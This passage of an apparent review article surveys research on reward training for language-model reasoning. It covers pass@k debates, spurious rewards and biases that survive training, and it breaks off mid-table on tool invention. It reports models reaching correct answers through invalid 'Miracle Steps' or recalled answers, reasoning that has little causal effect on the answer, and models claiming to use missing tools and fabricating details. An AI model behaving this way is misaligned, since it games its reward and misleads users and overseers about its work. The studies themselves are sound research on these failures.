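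Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that the published results conflict because the studies used tasks of different difficulty. The studies with negative results mostly test mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while several with positive results use artificial tasks that it hardly covers. Their explanation is plausible, but the starting model matters too. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary reward training on the same mathematics problems raised average pass@256 by 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by 15 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

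Another reason for the disagreement is that a new solution can consist almost entirely of familiar steps. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems with help from a reward-trained copy. The copy supplied the next token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, and the original model wrote the rest. Only 4% of the tokens came from the copy, but accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the copy's 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the copy alone.

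Training had thus changed a small number of decisions, and the original model could carry out the rest. Such small changes can still let a model solve a problem that it would practically never have solved before. Suppose a solution depends on 1,000 decisions, and the model makes each one correctly 99% of the time. It then completes the solution about once in 23,000 attempts. If training raises that rate to 99.9%, the model succeeds in 37% of attempts. Wu and colleagues make the related point that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so a "new" solution can only be one whose probability has risen from negligible to noticeable.

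The negative studies tested models with 32 billion weights or fewer, and the mathematics of 2026 has gone far beyond the problems they used. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, that he had found with the company's model Claude. No training text contained a proof to copy, so the limits in the older studies are not limits on what trained models can discover. But it is unclear how much reward training contributed, because stronger pretraining, human guidance and a longer search could also explain the proof. To separate these causes, researchers would have to test the same model before its reward training, with the same help and the same number of attempts.

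### Supplying a correct start

When a model never finds a right answer, a developer can supply part of the solution. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each right a quarter of the time. It solves the whole problem about 0.1% of the time, so all 8 samples in a group will almost always be wrong. If the developer provides the first three steps, the chance of success rises to 6.25%, and 40% of groups contain a right answer. The developer can then provide fewer steps as the model improves. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier method, reverse curriculum learning, that similarly starts training from the later parts of a solution.

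In their own method, the researchers sample the student model up to 256 times on each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs. They choose 10 problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it doesn't solve at all, and a stronger model writes complete solutions to them. The student model learns to imitate these solutions, then continues with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The researchers repeat this cycle three times.

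The table shows pass@256 in percent, averaged over the 2024 and 2025 AIME and MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reward training | With solutions and graded difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

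On average, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues also report that the trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a model had failed a test problem before training. That count is less reliable than the averages, because it includes 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whereas the model's pass@256 scores imply about 53. The main comparison also does not separate the effect of the supplied solutions from that of the graded difficulty.

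Other evidence suggests that supplied solutions can be enough. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than the original model at every k they tested. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, once by imitation and once by reward. On Minerva, the reward-trained model scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but the imitation-trained model scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%).

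A developer can also change the reward to keep the model from settling on one answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in each response and rewarded it for the number that were right. When a question has only one right answer, this amounts to rewarding pass@3. On short programming tasks, the model's first answer was right 49% of the time, compared with 29% for a model trained to give a single answer. On medical diagnosis, its first answer was right less often than the single-answer model's, at 42% against 50%. The method makes a model explore more of the answers it can already produce, but if all three are wrong in every response, the model still learns nothing from the reward about the right one.

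### Right answers from invalid steps

A model can cancel the sixes in 16/64 and get the correct answer, 1/4. This solution earns the same accuracy reward as a valid one because the reward depends only on the final answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes this example in its study of how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on that reward reached right answers by unsound reasoning.

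The researchers found six kinds of reasoning error. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Other solutions tested a few cases and declared a general rule, made a convenient assumption that happened to be true, or contained an error that did not affect the answer. Some relied on a numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get the correct value, 1/4. In the sixth kind, which the researchers call Miracle Steps, the model wrote several confused lines and then the correct result, with no reasoning to connect them.

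Memory may explain many of the Miracle Steps. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning first, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would do much worse. Mang and colleagues conclude that the model had probably seen some of the answers in pretraining and could recall them when its derivation failed.

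Larger models also made such errors. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly only through invalid reasoning, and tested the leading systems of 2025 on them. The reasoning was invalid in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems, because the researchers selected problems that tend to produce such errors.

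A model may also write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting the reasoning short at each point and making the model answer immediately. If the answer hardly changes wherever the cut falls, the model had in effect chosen it before reasoning. They also checked whether a second model, given only the reasoning with the answer removed, reached the same conclusion as when it could also see the question.

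Training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for right answers improved its accuracy. But in 19 of the 40 tasks the reasoning had less influence on the answer after training, and in 17 a second model was less able to reach the answer from the reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better, so the reward gave the model no incentive to improve its reasoning there.

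### Whether valid reasoning improves anyway

Rewarding only the answer can still favor valid reasoning, because valid reasoning leads to right answers more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this argument into a theorem. Let v be the share of responses with valid reasoning, α the chance that valid reasoning ends in a right answer, and β the same chance for invalid reasoning. The average reward is vα + (1 − v)β. Before any division by the spread, the average advantages are

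valid reasoning: (1 − v)(α − β)

invalid reasoning: −v(α − β)

If α is greater than β, training makes valid reasoning more common. Suppose 40% of responses use valid reasoning, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. The average advantage is then +0.36 for valid reasoning and −0.24 for invalid reasoning.

However, these averages include both right and wrong answers. In the example, a third of the right answers come from invalid reasoning, and each gets the same advantage (+0.46) as a right answer from valid reasoning. Invalid reasoning becomes less common only because it also produces many wrong answers.

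The pressure toward valid reasoning therefore nearly disappears when invalid reasoning rarely leads to a wrong answer. If the model can recall the answer to a question, β may be 0.95 when α is 1. With the same 40% of valid responses, the average advantage of valid reasoning is only +0.03. Once every response in a group is right, all the rewards are equal and the model learns no more from that question than if every response were wrong, so invalid steps can remain indefinitely.

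Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and found that after 180 steps, it answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its right answers still contained flawed reasoning. The share with valid reasoning did rise from the first steps of training, and it continued to rise on both easy and hard questions.

These researchers also used a stricter version of pass@k, which counts a sample only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. With ordinary pass@k, the original 32-billion-parameter model caught up with its reward-trained version, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the stricter measure, the trained model scored higher on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the original model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier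 sets of problems, and not at all on Minerva.

This supports the view that reward training improves reasoning, although an 8-billion-parameter model graded the solutions. Wen and colleagues ran this grader several times on each solution and checked some of its results by hand. The main risk is that the grader rejected valid solutions from the original model because they were short or untidy, which would exaggerate the trained model's lead. Yue and colleagues read a handful of AIME solutions themselves and found no such lead.

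Even if reward training improves reasoning on average, many unsound solutions remain. Mang and colleagues trained a model on the accuracy reward and gave it 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem. The model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but it did so with valid reasoning on only 26.7%.

### Rewarding the steps

Mang and colleagues then trained a model with a reward for the whole solution. A separate grading model scored each solution against a list of requirements written for that problem and lowered the score for logical gaps. The training raised the share of 2024 AIME problems that the model solved validly within 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6% and reduced Miracle Steps by 71%. The gap between right answers and validly reasoned ones narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points, so right answers with invalid reasoning were still common.

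Zhang, Neubig and Yue could check steps exactly because the program that generated their arithmetic problems also recorded the correct sequence of operations for each one. Adding a reward for correct steps raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems harder than those in training. A mixture of 20% answer reward and 80% step reward worked well, as did rewarding a right answer only if every step was correct.

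Yu and colleagues instead rewarded the two properties they had measured: how much the reasoning influenced the answer, and whether it was enough for a second model to reach that answer. Both properties improved with no loss of accuracy. A small amount of training on good examples of reasoning before the reward training also helped. Neither property guarantees that the steps are valid, because a model can rely on a clearly written mistake.

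The most demanding check is a formal proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer verifies every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified Alpöge and Claude's formal proof as correct. If the reward depends on such a check, an invalid proof gets no reward even when its conclusion is true, so β in the theorem is zero. However, the computer verifies only the formal statement, and a developer must still check that it matches the original question. The reward is also zero for every attempt at a theorem the model never proves, so even a perfect grader doesn't solve the problem of groups with no right answer.

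### Gains from random and wrong rewards

When a model's accuracy rises during reward training, the reward may not be the reason. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that contained little or no information about which answers were right. The table shows the gains in accuracy they reported on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
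|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The right answer, with a single training question | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

The gain from random rewards is surprising because a random reward has the same average for every response. Each response's expected advantage is therefore zero, so the updates should not push the model in any particular direction.

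*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a limit that GRPO places on how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 could rise to 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit never restricts its increase. Random updates then tend to favor what the model already does often. This model often reasoned in the style of computer code, which happened to improve its accuracy.

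Others dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes two alternatives. The first is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The second is that the effect depends on how strong the starting model is, since the bias from clipping seems too small to matter and random rewards have also improved some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

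The prompt can also affect the outcome of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. The model's final accuracy differed greatly depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. The instruction may have prompted useful behavior that some of the random updates then reinforced.

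Sometimes making a model start its solutions with a single word produces part of the accuracy gain from reward training, without that training. The reward-trained model that Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied began almost every solution with "Alright". When they made the original model begin with that word, its accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reward training.

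Measuring a model's accuracy too low before training can also make the gain look larger than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies reported in several papers on reward training, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardized results for the same models. They argue that reward training should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without any training.

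Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for right answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. The information in the reward therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gain. That share does not carry over to other models or tests, because random rewards brought little or no improvement in Llama and OLMo-2 models, and the gains from them largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. To measure what an incentive achieved on a particular model, a developer needs test questions that the model cannot have seen and a comparison run with random rewards.

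## Biases formed in pretraining that survive reward training

A pretrained model already has biases, such as favoring common phrases or letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Reward training weakens some of these biases, leaves others unchanged and strengthens a few. The effect depends largely on whether the bias lowers the model's reward on the training questions.

### What the log score rewards

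Pretraining uses the log score to grade predictions of text, so a perfect predictor reproduces the text's mistakes as often as they occur in each context. For example, it would repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains after the opening of a motivational speech, and contradict it after that of a neuroscience textbook. It has learned both the myth and the correction, and the prompt determines which one it writes. Later training can then fix the error by making the model answer as a textbook would, without teaching it any new facts.

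### Errors that depend on how likely the answer is

The same objective can cause errors on tasks where the likelihood of the text should not matter, such as decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Suppose a model has partly decoded a word in an unusual message, and the letters favor the right word over a more common one by 4 to 1. If the common word is 20 times as likely in ordinary text, a model that combines the two ratios, which is sensible when predicting text, will favor the wrong word by 5 to 1.

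In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted errors of this kind and found them in GPT-4. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. The familiarity of the task also mattered. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

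A year later, the same researchers tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1-preview was much more accurate than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. On some tasks, the only sign of difficulty with the rarer version was that the model reasoned longer. For example, it formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens when using second letters, which is the rarer task.

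These percentages are weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026, which reason for longer and can decode a cipher by running code. The underlying bias can still be measured in small models. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string gives no evidence for one shift over another, but each model was clearly biased toward some shifts, and the biases differed between models.

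### Tracing a bias to a stage of training

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigates where cognitive biases come from. The researchers took the pretrained versions of OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B and trained each separately on two sets of example instructions and responses, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination with three random seeds and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases.

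Most of the tests compare two versions of a question about a business decision. In the anchoring test, the model decides what share of some resources to allocate in both versions, but in one it first answers whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answer moved in the direction typical of people. The table gives the average score over the three seeds for ten of the biases.

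| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the wording of the same facts changes the choice) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (judging a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Hindsight (past events seem more predictable than they were) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Anchoring (a number mentioned earlier pulls the estimate towards it) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
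| Halo effect (one good trait improves the whole judgment) | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Endowment effect (overvaluing what one owns) | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Information bias (seeking information that can't affect the decision) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Status quo bias (preferring things as they are) | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Loss aversion (losses count for more than equal gains) | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
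| Negativity bias (bad news counts for more than good) | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

The score depends mainly on the pretrained model in the first four rows and on the instruction data in the last two. For each of the other 22 biases, changing the pretrained model or the instruction data moved the average score by 0.14 or less.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. They treated each model's scores as a point in space and used a silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1, to measure how well the points grouped. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral trained by other developers showed the same pattern.

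A silhouette score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlap heavily. Changing the pretrained model moved a bias score by about 0.10 on average across all 32 biases, while changing the instruction data moved it by about 0.07. The pretrained model mattered more for 18 biases and the instruction data for 13. Some of these differences are noise, since the three seeds for OLMo with Tulu-2 gave negativity scores of −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10. The experiment did not include reward training.

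Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed OLMo-3-7B through all its stages of training. They gave it 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly, and called it biased on a request if one answer made up more than 65% of 30 samples. The share of requests on which it was biased rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after training on human-style preferences, and 51.5% after reward training on checkable answers.

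Most of the growth was in biases that depended on the wording. The supervised version answered 42 in 73% of samples when asked for a random number, but in only 13% when the same request was set in an everyday situation, such as filling in a raffle ticket. Its choice of the monarch butterfly persisted through such changes 93% of the time. Vo and colleagues call biases that persist in this way "deep". These affected 9.8% of requests after pretraining and 12.6% at the end, so later training added few and did not remove them overall.

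Reward training can also strengthen a mechanism formed in pretraining. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that switch from a right answer to a wrong one because of a cue in the prompt, such as a user's guess or an irrelevant fact about the wrong option. They traced the switches to attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another. In three models, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the cue undid 69% to 92% of the switches. The pretrained models already had these heads, and most of them followed cues in plain text.

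The researchers then compared Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 models before and after their final stage of reward training. The cue had a stronger effect afterwards in 12 of 13 comparisons. But in plain text, cues swayed the fully trained models significantly less often than their pretrained versions in four of six families, so the increase in the final stage doesn't mean that later training as a whole makes models easier to sway.

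### Anchoring

Models now show almost no anchoring on some kinds of question but still show it on others. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, five anchoring questions from the collection of business decisions that Itzhak and colleagues used. Every model showed the bias, with scores from 0.11 to 0.20 and an average of 0.16.

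Across six biases, the reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly, and anchoring was as strong with the most reasoning as with none. For Claude and GPT-5.1, the comparison used the same weights with reasoning on and off, so it tests the effect of reasoning when answering, not the effect of reward training. DeepSeek's models come closer to a before-and-after comparison of reward training. The six biases averaged 0.275 for the reasoning model R1 and 0.249 for the related model V3, a difference that could be due to chance.

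The framing effect was reversed in all seven models, with an average score of −0.34, whereas OLMo had scored about 0.5 in the earlier experiment. Kraishan suggests that heavy preference training may have overcorrected the bias, which would mean that later training can reverse a bias without removing the underlying sensitivity. The models also had different pretraining, so this is only one possible explanation.

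In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models factual questions and, before they answered, showed them a number that supposedly came from a random-number generator. The number was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. On Jhang's index, 0 means that the number had no effect and 1 means that the estimate moved as much as the number did. The index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.04 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. For Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, it was 0.95. Qwen's estimates were therefore about 2.2 times as large after the high number as after the low one, while gpt-oss-120b's differed by about 3%.

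The kind of question may explain much of the difference between the two studies. If a model has learned the answer to a factual question, a random number adds no useful information, and an accuracy reward penalizes the model when the number skews its answer. A question about what share of a budget a manager should allocate has no answer key, so an accuracy reward never applies. A model might also reasonably treat the 74% figure as a hint about what the user has in mind. The effect of reasoning may also depend on the task. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations.

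### Neglect of base rates

Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result has the disease is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3%

A medical test might be right 90% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't. If 10% of people have the disease, someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having it, and if 30% have it, the chance is 79%. People often ignore this base rate and give a figure near 90% in every case. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 made this mistake about as often as people.

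Base-rate neglect has disappeared on problems that state the numbers clearly. Jhang varied the base rate in newly written scenarios and measured how strongly the models' answers responded, on a scale where 1 is correct and 0 is complete neglect. All the models tested scored close to 1, including Qwen3-8B without reasoning. These problems are common exercises with a single right answer, so training on checkable answers probably penalized neglect directly. But Jhang did not test the models before their reward training, so better pretraining could also explain the result.

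The errors returned when the numbers were part of a story. In a small follow-up with four problems per condition, Qwen3-8B was wrong by an average of 30 percentage points and the older GPT-4o-mini by 11. GPT-4o-mini's error fell to 6 points when the prompt made it write down the base rate, then the effect of the evidence, and then its estimate.

### The order of options

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better, but its verdict can change when the responses swap places. In *J1* (2025), Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues tried to correct this with a reward. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 22,000 pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. They gave one version the ordinary accuracy reward and rewarded another only if it chose the better response in both orders.

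| Training | Verdict changes with the order | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 30.2% |
| Accuracy reward, one random order per pair | 36.7% | 38.3% |
| Accuracy reward, both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% |
| Reward only if right in both orders | 28.7% | 43.9% |

Showing the model both orders made almost no difference until the reward depended on them together. To see why, suppose a judge relying on content alone would pick the better response with probability p. A judge that always picks the first response is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average accuracy reward is 0.5. If p is 0.55, this habit lowers its average reward by only 0.05, and if the judge can't tell which response is better, the habit doesn't lower it at all. Under the stricter reward, the same judge always earns 0, so the habit lowers its average reward by the full 0.55.

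The targeted reward had little effect on accuracy in a single order, which was 58.4%, compared with 59.2% for the version trained on both orders with the accuracy reward. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores each response separately, so order cannot affect the scores. It scored the two responses equally in 9.4% of pairs and the better one higher in 53.8%, more than any of the 8-billion-parameter judges in the table.

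Newer language-model judges vary in their biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the judges of 2026, but that all five it tested still favor longer responses. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no position bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong one in Claude Haiku 4.5. In 794 of the 908 cases where Haiku's verdict was inconsistent, it chose whichever response came second.

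A verdict that changes with the order of the parties can reflect instability rather than bias. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models ruled on legal disputes, and swapping the parties changed 57.8% of GPT-5-nano's rulings when it did minimal reasoning. Yet it ruled for the first party 51.3% of the time, so its rulings were unstable but showed no general preference for either position. More reasoning reduced the changes to 31.0%. GPT-5.1 changed 13.8% of its rulings with low reasoning and 17.2% with medium.

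### Familiar puzzles with changed details

A model that has read a famous puzzle many times may give the original answer even when the question has changed. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high often fell by more than 60% after small changes to elementary-school problems, and long reasoning did not seem to help.

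*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) provides evidence that familiar wording is a large part of why models miss changes to well-known puzzles. When puzzles were altered to make them trivial, reasoning models still gave the original solution about a fifth of the time. Every model did better when the same trivial puzzle had a different setting and wording. Some models might also have taken the change for a typing error and answered the question they thought the user meant.

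Reasoning can make the habit worse. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without reasoning correctly answered that the population never grows. The reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence.

Models make a similar error on a question that spread in early 2026 and isn't based on a famous puzzle. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all said to walk, although the car has to be there. A prompt that made the model state the goal before answering raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to the stated distance, which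 draws attention away from the unstated requirement. A newer model that answers correctly may have learned the answer from text about this question, so a fair test needs unpublished variations of it.

### Why a bias can survive

If a habit affects a share f of the training questions and lowers the chance of a right answer on them by d, removing it raises the average reward by f × d. Suppose a model habitually gives the familiar solution to problems that look familiar, but 1% of these problems have a changed detail, and the habit makes the model miss half of that 1%. Removing the habit would raise the average reward on familiar-looking problems by only 0.005. On the other 99%, the familiar solution earns the full reward, so training also reinforces the habit.

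Some habits cost nothing at all. Every butterfly is an acceptable answer to a request for a random butterfly, so an accuracy reward would have no reason to favor one over another. Many versions of GRPO also subtract a penalty, with some weight β, for moving away from the probabilities the model started with. For a single question, the best policy is then proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

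In theory, if two answers earn the same reward, reward training leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. A model that began by choosing the monarch butterfly nine times as often as the swallowtail would continue to do so. In real training, these ratios do change. In the experiment by Vo and colleagues, the share of biased requests grew at every stage. But equal rewards don't push the ratios back towards equality.

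Reward training probably fails to remove the habit of following the cues that Gupta and colleagues studied because the training questions seldom expose it. Mathematics problems with checkable answers seldom include a misleading hint, and their details are usually relevant. A model that attends more to everything in the prompt may therefore earn more reward in training and be easier to mislead afterwards.

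### Training on questions that expose the bias

If a bias survives because the reward never penalized it on the training questions, adding questions on which the reward does penalize it should weaken it. The cause would then be the choice of training data, and the same kind of reward could remove the bias. The J1 experiment supports this explanation for order effects, although it doesn't establish that the bias came from pretraining. After the experiment, 28.7% of verdicts still depended on the order. Some of those pairs may have been too hard for the model. Even without the stricter reward, a 70-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on only 21.9% of pairs.

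Vo and colleagues tried to remove biases in arbitrary choices through further supervised training for variety. Deep biases fell by 4.5 percentage points and wording-dependent biases by 10.3, and the researchers conclude that deep biases are harder to remove. But deep biases were less common to begin with, and both kinds fell by about two-fifths relative to the rates found after supervised fine-tuning (10.8% and 25.0%). Changing the prompt instead of the weights reduced deep biases by 1.6 points and wording-dependent biases by 5.8, a smaller proportional reduction for the deep ones.

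It is less clear how far such training carries over to forms of the bias it didn't cover. The cue experiments give some reason for optimism, because different cues work through largely the same heads. When Gupta and colleagues left one type of cue out of their search, the heads they found still undid 60% to 98% of the switches that cue caused. Training against one type might therefore weaken the others. The base-rate problems suggest less carryover, since Qwen3-8B used the base rate almost correctly when the numbers were set out clearly but made large errors when they were part of a story.

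## How to tell which errors incentives can fix

Errors with different causes can look alike, and a fix for one may not work on another. Seven tests help tell them apart. The tests of the reward and the algorithm come first because a fault in either would distort the results of the other tests.

### Test 1: Compute the reward's optimum

The developer works out the average reward for each way the model could respond to a question, including declining to answer and being wrong on purpose. If the error earns more than the intended behavior, the reward is the problem. If the two earn the same, the reward didn't create the error but can't remove it either.

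One reward in recent use gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5, whether it is 0.6 or 0.95, so the reward provides no incentive to distinguish the two. Damani and colleagues trained a model on this reward, then told it never to decline and asked for its confidence. Its expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, close to the 0.37 from training with the accuracy reward and far above the 0.03 from RLCR.

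Training doesn't always reach the optimum, so the calculation can be misleading. The accuracy reward minus the log score favors giving up on hard questions, and Damani and colleagues tested whether models learn to do this. In a simple game, the model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give up by answering −1, which was always wrong, with zero confidence. With the log score, the model answered −1 almost every time and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it made real predictions, got 34.4% right and had an ECE of 0.02. At that accuracy, a prediction made with 34.4% confidence earns an average reward of about −0.30 with the log score and 0.12 with the Brier score, while giving up earns 0 with either.

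The same log reward did not cause this problem on HotpotQA, where the model kept answering, with an accuracy of 59.5% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07. A theoretical flaw in a reward may therefore be unrelated to the errors a developer sees.

The developer can take a few hundred of the model's responses, correct the error by hand, and score both versions with the real grader. If the corrected versions earn more reward on average, the reward isn't keeping the error in place. This check also catches grading mistakes, which an algebraic analysis of the reward misses if it assumes a perfect grader.

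### Test 2: Keep the reward and change the algorithm

The developer retrains the same starting model on the same questions with the same reward, changing only one part of the algorithm. The first part to test is the division by the spread of rewards. Removing it cut ECE from 0.29 to 0.04 in the gene experiment. Both versions have the same optimum because they have the same reward, so a difference in results larger than the usual variation between runs must come from the algorithm. The developer needs several runs of each version to measure that variation.

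Dropping the division also changes the size of the updates, so one run may be further along than the other after the same number of steps. It is fairer to compare them once both have stopped improving. An error that remains after every change may still come from something all the algorithms share, such as learning only from answers the model samples.

A wider comparison can show whether reward training causes an error at all. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studied models that invent tools. Each request needed a particular tool, such as one for looking up a restaurant's address, but the model had either no tool or an irrelevant one. A response counted as an invention if it claimed to use the missing tool or made up the information. One model reported that the Blue Elephant Restaurant was at "123 Delicious St, Foodville".

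| Model | Training or setting | Inventions with no tool | Inventions with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No further training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward training without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward training with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 74.3% | 78.7% |
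| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning switched off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning switched on | 5.4% | 56.8% |

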